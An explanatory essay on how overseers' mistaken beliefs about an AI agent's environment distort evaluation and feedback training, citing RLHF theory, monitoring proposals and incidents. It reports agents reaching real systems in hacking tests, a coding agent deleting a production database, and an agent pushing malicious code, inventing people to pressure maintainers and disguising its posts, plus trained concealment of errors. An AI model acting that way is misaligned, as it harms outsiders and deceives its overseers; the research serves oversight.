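# How overseers' mistaken beliefs about an AI agent's environment undermine oversight

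## What an overseer has to know about an agent's environment

In 2026, evaluators gave several versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a series of hacking exercises and told them they had no internet access. The models did have access, because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew the connection was open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models broke into the systems of three real organisations while looking for their practice targets.

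An overseer is anyone who evaluates, trains or monitors an AI system. The term also covers an automated grader acting for such a person, since a grader inherits the assumptions of whoever wrote it. Overseers rely on beliefs about what the system can reach, what its actions cause and what the stored records show. Together these beliefs form the overseer's environment model. When part of it is false, scores, feedback and safety judgements can be wrong even though everybody follows the procedure. That is roughly what happened at Anthropic, where people wrote the prompts, ran the exercises and stored the results as usual, but one sentence of the prompt was false and its writers believed it.

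### Agents, tools and scorers

An agent is an AI system that works towards a task over many steps by using tools, which are functions the model can call to do things beyond writing text, such as running a program or looking something up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes software named Inspect for running its tests, and UK AISI's *Tutorial* includes a small example with all the usual parts of such a test. The model has a Linux machine and two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code. It has to find a piece of text, called the flag, hidden somewhere on the machine, which makes this a capture-the-flag exercise in security terms. The model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it submits an answer or reaches a cap of 30 messages.

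The tools run inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching outside systems. When the run ends, a scorer checks whether the agent completed the task. A scorer can be a program or another AI system. Here it is a program that passes the agent if its answer contains the flag. Inspect also stores a transcript of the run, including the agent's tool calls, their results and its chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it acts.

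Very little of this is checked automatically. The scorer only compares two pieces of text, so an agent that found the flag in a file somebody forgot to delete gets the same mark as one that solved the puzzle. One line of configuration specifies the sandbox, but somebody has to check separately whether the resulting machine is isolated.

Overseers use this machinery to evaluate, train and monitor agents. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually before release. Anthropic runs its hacking evaluations without the safeguards in its public products because it wants to measure the underlying model, and it acknowledges that this is safe only if the containment holds. The safety of an evaluation can therefore depend heavily on a belief about the sandbox. In training by feedback, people or scorers mark the model's attempts, and the training makes highly marked behaviour more likely,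 so a mistaken mark can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Monitoring in use means watching an agent do real work and stepping in when something goes wrong. An overseer with a mistaken belief about the environment may not notice a problem until the agent has already done damage.

Faulty environments are common enough to matter. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company flagged more than 10% of them for faults, which ranged from misconfiguration and broken tasks to reward hacking (earning a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend). The figure is self-reported and comes from one company, and not every fault necessarily began as a false belief. But the environments were in production use, so someone had presumably believed they worked properly.

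### Affordances, dynamics and observation

An overseer can be wrong about what an agent can reach, what its actions lead to, or what the record shows. One ordinary software accident involved all three errors. In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The database was hosted by a cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours.

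An affordance is something the agent can actually do or reach in its environment, whether or not anyone intended it. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) gives internet access as an example, and separates affordances from capabilities (what a system could do, given the chance) and propensities (what it tends to do). Affordances determine which capabilities a system can currently exercise, so a model skilled at hacking poses very different risks in a sealed machine than with a network connection. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also considers propensities and affordances alongside capabilities, though it counts the degree of human oversight as an affordance too.

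The unexpected affordance at PocketOS was an access token, a string that works as a password for programs. The agent found it on the user's machine. Staff had created the token to add and remove web domains, and the customer wrote, in a passage quoted by The Daily WTF, that "we had no idea" it could also delete production data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes that the token had the widest access Railway offers and that the process of creating one did not make the narrower choices obvious.

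Environment dynamics are what follows from each action the agent can take. In Railway's dashboard, a deletion waited 48 hours and the user could undo it. The same deletion, sent by a program through Railway's interface for software, took effect at once and for good. Anyone who had learned from the dashboard what "delete" does would have been wrong about what it did for the agent. (Railway has since given both routes the 48-hour delay.)

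An overseer is also wrong about the environment's dynamics if they believe a task can be solved as set when no sequence of actions leads to success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* takes an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for agents. Suppose a task asks for a script without naming the file path, but the scorer looks for the script at one particular path. The agent can do the work correctly and still fail. Anthropic advises that with the best current models, a pass rate of 0% over many attempts most often means the task is broken. An overseer who assumes the task is sound will mistake this result for a lack of skill. Anthropic also warns that when a target is offline or a challenge has no solution, agents often look for other ways through and may leave the intended scope of the test.

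Errors of observation arise when the record does not match what happened. An agent can end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. It cites WebArena, a test for web-browsing agents, where the scorer checks that an order exists in the underlying system, not just that the confirmation page appeared. In the PocketOS case, the record looked worse than the facts. The deletion made the backups appear unavailable on screen, and the founder reported them gone. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite, and it recovered the data.

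### Wrong goals and misjudged agents

Two other failures can produce the same bad verdicts but need different remedies. In one, the overseer wants the wrong thing. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates evaluators who pursue the wrong goals, through bias or malice or because the developer chose them badly, from evaluators who mean well but cannot oversee well. Someone who rewards an answer for flattering their politics has usually seen the answer clearly, so showing them more of the environment would not change their verdict.

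*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists three obstacles that even well-meaning evaluators can face: they may not have access to the whole run, they may have access but lack the competence to judge it, or they may be unable to turn their own values into an explicit number. The paper's example of missing competence is an attempted mathematical proof. A reader who lacks the mathematical skill can see every line and still mistake a flawed proof for a correct one, so better logging would not help.

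The overseer may also misjudge the agent's aims. An overseer who knows every permission an agent holds can still be wrong about what it will try to do with them. In Apollo Research's terms, this is a mistake about the agent's propensities.

In real incidents these causes tend to occur together, and the people involved have an interest in naming only one. After the Financial Times linked a December 2025 disruption at Amazon's cloud business to an AI tool, Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and called this an access problem, "not an AI autonomy issue". The permissions may well explain why the disruption was possible, but they don't explain why the tool took one action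 and not another. At PocketOS, a token allowed the agent to delete a database, but nobody told it to do so. By Abdelwahab's account, it judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

In July 2026, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to behave as their developers intend. After a longer investigation, which added a fourth incident, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about the evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued the task recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all of the incidents. Both findings can be true, because the overseers' false belief that the connection was closed is a separate problem from what the models did with it. Closing the connection would have left the models' behavior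 undiscovered.

### The robot hand of 2017

This problem predates language-model agents. In June 2017 OpenAI, working with DeepMind's safety team, published a method for training an AI system from human judgements, for tasks where success is hard to define with a formula. As OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes it, the system begins by acting at random. Periodically, a person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A program then finds the reward function that best explains the person's picks, where a reward function is a rule that gives behaviour a numerical score. The system trains to score well under that rule, and the person compares more clips where the system is most uncertain which is better.

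A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these either-or judgements. Making them took one person less than an hour, while the figure practised for about 70 simulated hours.

In another task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators saw a flat picture of the three-dimensional scene, and the system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and their approval trained the hand to hover there. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, although OpenAI wrote of policies that "trick" the evaluators, because the training strengthened whatever earned approval. The evaluators wanted the right behavior, but they mistakenly believed that the video showed whether the hand was holding anything.

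OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. Casper and colleagues class limited observation as a tractable problem, one that better methods can address without giving up on human feedback. That seems fair for the robot hand, although someone first had to realise the video was misleading. OpenAI described the case in a few sentences and an animation and didn't report how often evaluators were fooled, so the case illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. Lang and Forré cite it as an early case of feedback going wrong because of what evaluators believed about an AI's behaviour, and use it as the starting point for a formal treatment. They also cite a later experiment in which a language model altered a file and so convinced a simulated evaluator that a checklist was complete.

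### Why agents leave more room for error

The overseer of a simple chatbot can read the whole prompt and the whole response. They may still judge the response badly. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even though they had no time limit and could read everything they were judging.

An agent's tools act on an environment that the overseer is not looking at. Each tool gives the agent more ways to act, and each action changes the state from which the next one starts, so mistakes can propagate and compound, as Anthropic notes. To judge step 40 of a run, an overseer needs to know what the previous 39 steps did to the environment.

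The length of the record is another obstacle. UK AISI generates thousands of transcripts in its automated safety evaluations, many of them dozens of pages long, and it analysed 6,390 in one case study. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. When Anthropic searched for further cases, it scanned about 481 million transcripts by machine for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed the 9.2 million that showed any to Claude for review. No human staff could read that much. Casper and colleagues note that limits on time and attention can amount to not having the information at all. An overseer who has a transcript but hasn't read it is therefore in much the same position as the people watching the robot hand. Giving the reading to another AI system helps, but it adds to the overseer's environment model the belief that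 this system catches what matters.

More capable agents also find ways to complete a task that its designers did not anticipate. In a customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer got a better result than the expected answer would have given, but the test scored this as a failure. That loophole was harmless, but hacking evaluations reward agents for probing their surroundings with persistence and ingenuity, and evaluators run them many thousands of times, as Anthropic observes. If an agent would stumble on an open connection in one run out of a thousand, the chance of this happening at least once in five thousand independent runs is above 99%.

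## How false beliefs about the environment produce wrong feedback

Suppose someone has to choose between two runs of an agent that installs software, and the installation failed in both. One log ends in an error message. The other looks clean because the agent suppressed its error messages. The person picks the run with the clean log, and training then makes the agent more likely to suppress error messages.

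In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a mathematical theory of cases like this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used in the backflip and robot hand examples. Earlier theory assumed that the people comparing the agent's runs could see everything that happened. Lang and colleagues worked out what training produces when those people see only part of it.

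### What training learns from a partial view

A run of the agent is a sequence of states of its environment. Its true return, G, is the total value the evaluator would place on the run if they knew everything that happened in it. But the evaluator sees only an observation, o, such as a log file. From o they form a belief, B, which gives a probability to each run that might lie behind the log. They value the log at the average of G over those runs, weighted by B. This average is the apparent return, G_obs:

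G_obs(actual run) = the sum, over every possible run s, of B(s given o) × G(s)

The evaluator's values go into this formula undistorted. Any error comes in through B.

The theory also assumes that people usually pick the option they value more, and that they do so more reliably the bigger the difference in value (Boltzmann rationality). If evaluators see whole runs, a program can calculate the difference in G between two runs from how often evaluators prefer one to the other. With enough comparisons, it can reconstruct G completely, except for a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. If evaluators see only logs, the same calculation gives differences in G_obs. The program can't detect the error, because it treats each choice as a judgement of the run itself.

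Given unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF therefore selects the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs. The proof assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. Collecting more comparisons from the same evaluators won't help, since this only makes the estimate of G_obs more precise. The problem also affects direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that doesn't use a separate reward function.

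Real people don't compute averages over possible runs. Lang and colleagues regard their assumption as optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. This seems reasonable, though they haven't shown it.

A partial view does no harm if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and exactly how the environment works, and reasons perfectly. Such an evaluator would value every policy correctly on average, even without a log, by calculating how often the agent fails. A partial view does harm only because the evaluator doesn't know everything about the agent or its environment.

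### A driver installation in numbers

An evaluator needs only a little optimism to give wrong feedback, as a simplified version of the paper's main example shows with invented numbers. An agent is asked to install a graphics driver. The evaluator values success at 5, failure with a visible error at -5, and failure with a hidden error at -6, because a hidden fault is harder to fix. Declining the job is worth 0. A successful installation prints nothing, so a log with no error could mean success or a hidden failure.

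If an evaluator who sees no error believes success has probability p, a silent log appears to be worth 5p - 6(1 - p), or 11p - 6. This is higher than the -5 for a visible failure whenever p is above 1/11. Training therefore favours the hidden error over the visible one unless the evaluator is more than 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. It also favours hiding an error over declining the job when p is above 6/11, or about 55%.

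Neither threshold depends on how often the installation really works. Suppose it works 20% of the time, and the evaluator believes that a silent log means success 80% of the time.

| Policy | True average value | Average value as it appears to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the job | 0 | 0 |
| Install and show errors | -3 | -3.44 |
| Install and hide errors | -3.8 | 2.8 |

Training selects the worst of the three.

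Even an evaluator who knows the true success rate can give wrong feedback. Suppose the installation really does work 80% of the time. Hiding errors is then worth 2.8, and the evaluator rates it correctly. Showing errors is worth 3, but the evaluator rates it at only 1.24, so training still selects hiding. If an agent that shows errors produces a log without any, the installation has certainly worked. But the evaluator doesn't know which kind of agent produced the log, so they lower the rating to allow for a hidden failure.

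The paper's own version has two steps. The agent installs the drivers and then may try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. A successful CUDA installation always leaves a message, so if the log stops after the drivers, either the agent stopped there or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. The penalty is 5 for a visible failure and 5 + r for a hidden one, where r is the extra penalty for hiding. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure has probability q marks down a log that stops after the drivers by q(5 + r), so hiding a failure scores better than showing it whenever q is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, training favors open logging only if the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely. If the evaluator dislikes concealment much more, say r = 15, the threshold falls to 25%.

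However, a suspicious evaluator can also give wrong feedback. If CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop. Ordinary RLHF never selects this policy as long as CUDA has any chance of working. It selects the hidden attempt when the evaluator is trusting. When the evaluator is suspicious, stopping quietly looks too much like hiding something, so RLHF selects an open attempt that will probably fail.

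### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe these outcomes using two kinds of error. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero if there is no excess. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these over all the runs it produces.

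A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator. The agent that hides its failed installations meets this definition. The definition does not depend on the agent's intent.

A policy shows overjustification when it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but is truly worse. The agent corrects the evaluator's pessimism but gives up more to do so than the correction is worth. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week and spends the whole hour explaining last week's work, when 15 minutes would be enough. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

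By the paper's main result, Theorem 4.5, deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways for the training to go wrong if each state always produces the same observation. A policy that RLHF would select but that is not truly optimal must show one or both of them, compared with any truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select.

For any policy, the apparent average return minus the true average return equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The selected policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so this gap must be larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have a higher average overestimation error than the optimal policy, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation, or a lower average underestimation error, which meets the definition of overjustification.

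*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates this as an inequality: the selected policy's extra evaluation error must be at least as large as the true value lost by selecting it. In the table above, hiding errors has a true value 3.8 lower than declining, and the evaluator overrates it by 6.6.

The theorem doesn't quantify how much value is lost or show that every misjudgement does harm. The paper includes examples where training finds the best policy even though the evaluator overrates it.

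A second example in the paper shows overjustification on its own. After installing the programming language Python, an agent may install NumPy, a mathematical library for it. By default the installer reports only errors, so a successful installation produces a silent log. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but the evaluator dislikes long logs. Suppose the installation has an even chance of success and the penalty for a long log is 1. If the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, training selects an agent that skips NumPy and gets credit for installing it. Below 30%, training selects an agent that installs NumPy with the detailed log. Training never selects the best policy, which is to install NumPy with the default log, because skipping the installation produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible error.

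Lang and colleagues checked these predictions with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they set. They fitted reward functions to its choices over 28 pairs of runs, computed the best policy for each, and varied the evaluator's beliefs and the penalties. In the driver example, the agent switched between hiding and open logging exactly where the formula predicts. The NumPy results matched the theory except in four settings, where the agent chose the long log although the theory predicted it would skip the job. This is a good check of the algebra, but it doesn't show what real evaluators believe when they see an empty log.

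Some evidence comes from a 2024 experiment, cited by Lang and Forré, in which language models misled human evaluators with limited time or competence into overrating the models' answers and programs. In another experiment they cite, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

### Evaluators who are wrong about what an action does

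An evaluator can see every action an agent takes and still misjudge the consequences. For example, an evaluator who knew Railway's delete function only from the dashboard, where deletions are delayed by 48 hours, might have marked the PocketOS agent's deletion as a minor mistake.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) analyses this kind of mistake by giving the human and the agent separate "domains". The human's domain contains the human's beliefs about which actions the agent can take and where each one leads. The agent's domain contains the actions and consequences it actually works with. The human also has expectations about which states the agent should reach or avoid. Formally, an expectation is a limit on how often the agent visits a set of states, so "never go there" is a limit of zero.

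The human then writes a reward function meant to bring about what they expect. Mechergui and Sreedharan call the reward function human-sufficient if every policy the human thinks the agent might adopt would meet all the expectations in the human's domain. They call it misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the agent's domain violates an expectation there. A reward function can be both human-sufficient and misspecified, and the human cannot notice this from within their own domain.

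In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. The right switch leads to a safe end state and the left to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing further after pressing either. The human wants the safe state but mistakenly believes that only the left switch leads to it. Any reward function the human would accept must therefore make pressing left the best choice, so the agent presses left and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward function that got the agent to safety would have to favour the right switch, and the human would reject it as an obvious mistake.

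This proves the paper's Theorem 1, which states that for some pairs of domains and some expectations, no human-sufficient reward function gives the desired result in the agent's domain. The theorem holds even if the human correctly assumes that the agent will optimise whatever reward it gets.

The proof depends on what the human can reward. In this formalism, a reward belongs to a state and the action taken there, and the run ends after one press, so the human can score only the press. If the human could reward arrival in the safe state, an agent that knew the real wiring would press the right switch and the problem would disappear. The theorem therefore matters most when people score an agent's individual steps. It matters less when they can score results, provided they can check those results, which is the difficulty in the silent log problem.

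Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that inverse reward design, an earlier method, is wrong to look for one "true" reward function behind what a human specifies. The human's expectation (reach the safe state) carries over from one domain to the other, even when no reward function does. They therefore propose inferring the human's expectations and asking the human about the doubtful ones.

The consequences an evaluator expects from an action also depend on how competent they think the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If the evaluator prefers it because they assume perfect driving, but the trained car is slightly clumsy, their feedback has taught the car to take a road where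 it could drive off the cliff. The evaluator's mistaken belief is more about the car than the road, but it distorts the feedback in the same way.

For a simple setting with noise-free preferences over single steps, Dandekar and colleagues prove that if the evaluator misjudges the value of one action in one state by d, the trained policy loses at most d/(1 - γ). The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. If γ is 0.99, the loss could be up to 100 times the misjudgement.

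They also ran a small simulation of the cliff problem on a seven-by-seven grid, with agents that made random moves at different rates. Feedback was generally, but not always, most useful when the simulated evaluator assumed the agent's true rate. At a rate of 50%, agents trained on feedback that assumed the correct rate scored -7.36 on average, against -8.45 when the evaluator assumed no random moves. But at a rate of 10%, feedback that assumed no random moves did better than feedback that assumed the correct rate (3.11 against 1.47).

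The same paper includes an experiment with 259 participants, 146 of whom passed the attention checks. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pairing a faster drive with a more cautious one, both legal. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group).

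The effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, and the analysis used only participants' highest-confidence answers. But all the groups judged clips from the same pool, so the result is direct evidence that people's beliefs about an agent change how they judge it. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators samples of the agent's current behaviour before they start. The samples have to be representative, because anyone who picked only the good ones could steer the feedback.

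### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

When training credits feedback to the wrong behaviour, one remedy is to credit it to the behaviour the evaluator believed they saw. Lang and Forré explain the idea with the robot hand. Suppose an evaluator approves of a clip in which the hand hovers in front of the ball, and the developers know that the evaluator believed the hand was holding it. The approval is then good evidence that the evaluator likes holding, so the developers can train the hand to hold the ball without correcting the evaluator's belief about the clip.

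To do this systematically, developers need a belief model, a formal description of what an evaluator concludes from what they observe. Lang and colleagues had already tried using one with the simulated evaluator from their installation examples. They gave the training program the evaluator's exact beliefs after seeing each log and had it search for a reward function that explained the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. This corrected version found the best policy in three of the four settings they tested, in all of which ordinary RLHF had failed to find it.

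The failure in the remaining setting has a general cause, which the driver numbers can illustrate. Suppose the developers know that the evaluator thinks a silent log means success with probability 0.8, and that the evaluator values such a log at 2.8. They want to work out the value of a success, a, and the value of a hidden failure, b. All they have is one equation:

0.8a + 0.2b = 2.8

The evaluator's real values, a = 5 and b = -6, satisfy it. So do a = 1 and b = 10, but an agent trained on those values would try to fail in secret. The evaluator would give identical feedback in both cases, so it is impossible to tell which pair is right, however much data is collected.

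Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. They show that it is zero in some environments, including the NumPy example, so the feedback determines the true return up to a constant. In others, it is large enough that a reward function that fits the feedback perfectly can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF would. One of their three successes came in a setting where ambiguity remains according to the theory, and they attribute that success to luck.

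### Belief models made of features

A belief model that assigns a probability to every possible run is unworkable for any real agent, because nobody thinks that way or could write the model down. Lang and Forré (2025) replace the runs with features, which are the higher-level properties an evaluator cares about. For code, these might be whether it works and whether it has a security hole.

Each run has a true profile, which records how strongly each feature is present. The evaluator puts a value on each feature, and the true return is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by its value. The feedback is the same sum calculated from the features the evaluator believes are present. Developers who know what the evaluator believed can infer the values from the feedback and then apply those values to the true profiles.

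In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator misses a security hole. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evaluator values working code at 2 and a security hole at -10. They give a working program with a hole a 2 because they don't notice the hole. Under ordinary training, the AI learns that programs with holes are fine. With a model of the evaluator's beliefs, the developers attribute the 2 to the working code, but they learn nothing about how the evaluator values holes, because a value of +100 fits the feedback just as well as -10.

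The evaluator then looks at another program with a hole, spots the hole this time, and gives the program -8. The developers can infer that a hole is worth -10, and therefore that the earlier program was really worth -8 too, without anyone having to go back and correct the first judgement.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. A sufficient condition is that every possible run's true profile is a weighted combination of profiles the evaluator believed in. In practice, this means the evaluator must sometimes think they see each bad feature that can occur. This is much weaker than requiring the evaluator never to miss anything, but the condition still fails if there are faults that no evaluator ever detects, and those may well be the ones an overseer most needs to worry about.

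Developers don't know an evaluator's exact list of features. Lang and Forré show that developers can instead use a substitute belief model, as long as it "covers" the true one. A model covers the true one if, for every set of values the evaluator might hold, it can reproduce both the resulting feedback and the resulting true returns. If a covering model is also complete, fitting it to the feedback recovers the true return.

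They suggest building the substitute from a foundation model, a large AI system trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The model converts its input into a long list of internal numbers. The developers would first give it only what the evaluator saw, and find a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts the evaluator's feedback. They would then give it the full record of a run and apply the same weights to the resulting numbers. In effect, this applies the evaluator's values to facts that the evaluator didn't have, which the foundation model supplies.

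This only works if a linear rule can translate the system's internal numbers into human features. Lang and Forré suggest that such a rule may exist, citing research on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers down into features people can recognise.

The system must also misunderstand things in the same way as the evaluator. This is easy if the evaluator only lacks information, since hiding the same information from the system should produce the same gap. It is much harder if the evaluator sees everything but lacks the skill to judge it. A system that is good at security will notice the hole in the program even when it is standing in for someone who missed it. Lang and Forré suggest telling the system to think like a typical human evaluator, retraining it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the "most speculative part" of the proposal.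 They also cite work showing that a model's internal numbers can reflect the truth of a statement even when its output is false, so a system may give the answers a fallible evaluator would give without thinking the way the evaluator does.

### Whether anyone can get the belief model right

The method replaces the false assumption that the evaluator saw what happened with a more detailed assumption about what the evaluator believed, which can also be false. In the security example, suppose the developers wrongly think the evaluator missed the hole in both programs. They then treat both scores, 2 and -8, as verdicts on plain working code. The best fit is -3, so the agent learns to avoid writing code that works.

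Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred return. This guarantee applies only when there is no ambiguity, and it weakens as the environment gets closer to being ambiguous. Lang and Forré leave an equivalent result for features to future work.

More fundamentally, developers can only model mistakes they know about. When Claude reached the internet during its hacking exercises, the people running them believed the connection was closed. If they had written a belief model for the evaluators, they would presumably have listed "no internet access" as a fact about the environment, and the feedback would have been just as wrong. Belief models can help when evaluators have a known handicap, such as a flat picture or a log that omits successes, but they offer little protection against a mistake the developers share.

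There is also little experimental evidence. Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training on two toy problems with a simulated evaluator. Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical and ends by proposing experiments, including a test of whether a foundation model can reproduce an evaluator's blind spots at all. Dandekar and colleagues studied real people but did not train an agent on their answers. None of these papers trains a large language model using a model of real evaluators' beliefs, so it is not yet known whether the approach would work at that scale.

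Li and colleagues, writing in November 2026, doubt that it would. They object that developers have to specify the evaluator's possible beliefs by hand, and that such specifications don't transfer to the open-ended work that agents do. The objection is strong against the 2024 version but weaker against the still untested foundation-model proposal, which tries to avoid writing anything by hand.

Their alternative is to improve what the overseer sees. The agent still earns reward for what the evaluator observes. A second AI system, the monitor, reads the full record of the run and criticizes anything deceptive in it. A verifier, also an AI system, checks the criticism against the record. If the verifier confirms the criticism, the monitor gains reward and the agent loses reward. The monitor and the agent train together, so the monitor can adapt as the agent finds new ways to look good.

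Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is always right and the penalties outweigh what the agent gains by deception, the only stable outcome is an honest agent with an accurate monitor. The result still holds with an imperfect verifier if the verifier's average error on any criticism stays below half the score at stake and the penalties remain large enough. In tests, the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. It also raised the rate of tasks completed without deception by 15.3% in question answering and 39.8% in online shopping.

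The agents in these tests were small language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The monitor also needs the full record. Monitoring would deal with the hidden installation error as long as the record included the failed command. If the record omits something, the monitor has the same problem as the evaluator with the silent log.

Lang and colleagues mention other options. Developers could fully investigate some runs and rely on partial views of the rest. Evaluators could also question the AI about what they can't see, which raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. But Lang and colleagues' more modest practical advice is to be careful about using RLHF where evaluators have only a partial view and, if possible, to make sure evaluators can see the whole environment.

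## Writing down what the overseer assumes

Showing evaluators the whole environment is good advice, but it is hard to follow when nobody knows which part they have wrong. People can test a belief only after somebody has stated it, so before a run the overseer can write down the assumptions everyone is relying on and the reasons for believing them. After an incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an account of what it had assumed, which shows what such a list might contain.

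### The AISI incident

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents attempt hacking challenges. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous behaviour to measure the most the models could do. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

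In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

In the most serious case, the agent searched the internet for words related to its task and found an unrelated open-source project. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, it apparently mistook the project for part of the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into the project and invented people to put pressure on the maintainers. It also got round some restrictions on GitHub, the site hosting the project, and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It remains unclear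 how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this question by replaying the incident in simulation.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

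Unlike Anthropic's evaluators, AISI knew that its connection was open. It was wrong about what agents would do with it.

### Finding the assumptions

Safety engineers can find beliefs like this with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that grew out of an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises Leveson's main insight that most accidents in complex, software-reliant systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, which can happen without any component breaking. In this theory, a controller is any person, team or program that makes decisions about a process, and its process model is its picture of that process and the surroundings. If the process model doesn't match the real state of the system, a controller can work exactly as designed and still cause an accident. The overseer's environment model is a process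 model.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the method in four stages. The example here applies them to AISI's evaluation, though AISI itself did not publish such an analysis.

The analyst first names the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned would find unacceptable, such as harm to somebody outside the test. The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough, such as an agent being able to contact strangers while nobody is watching. The analyst can restate this hazard as the constraint that no agent may contact strangers unwatched.

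The next stage is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The evaluation team writes the prompt, grants network access and stops runs, and it receives feedback such as transcripts and security alerts. A diagram of AISI's set-up would have shown that no feedback channel was built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

In the third stage, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe: the controller fails to give it, gives it in a form that creates a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time. For example, if the team withholds the command "grant internet access", the agent can't fetch its tools and the team may underestimate what it can do. The team could also grant access to the whole internet when a few sites would be enough, grant access before monitoring is in place, or leave access on after the agent has its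 tools.

Finally, the analyst asks why a competent controller would do any of these things. Experienced evaluators might leave the whole internet open, for example, because they believe the agent will only use it to download tools. The analyst can then list that belief so that somebody can question it.

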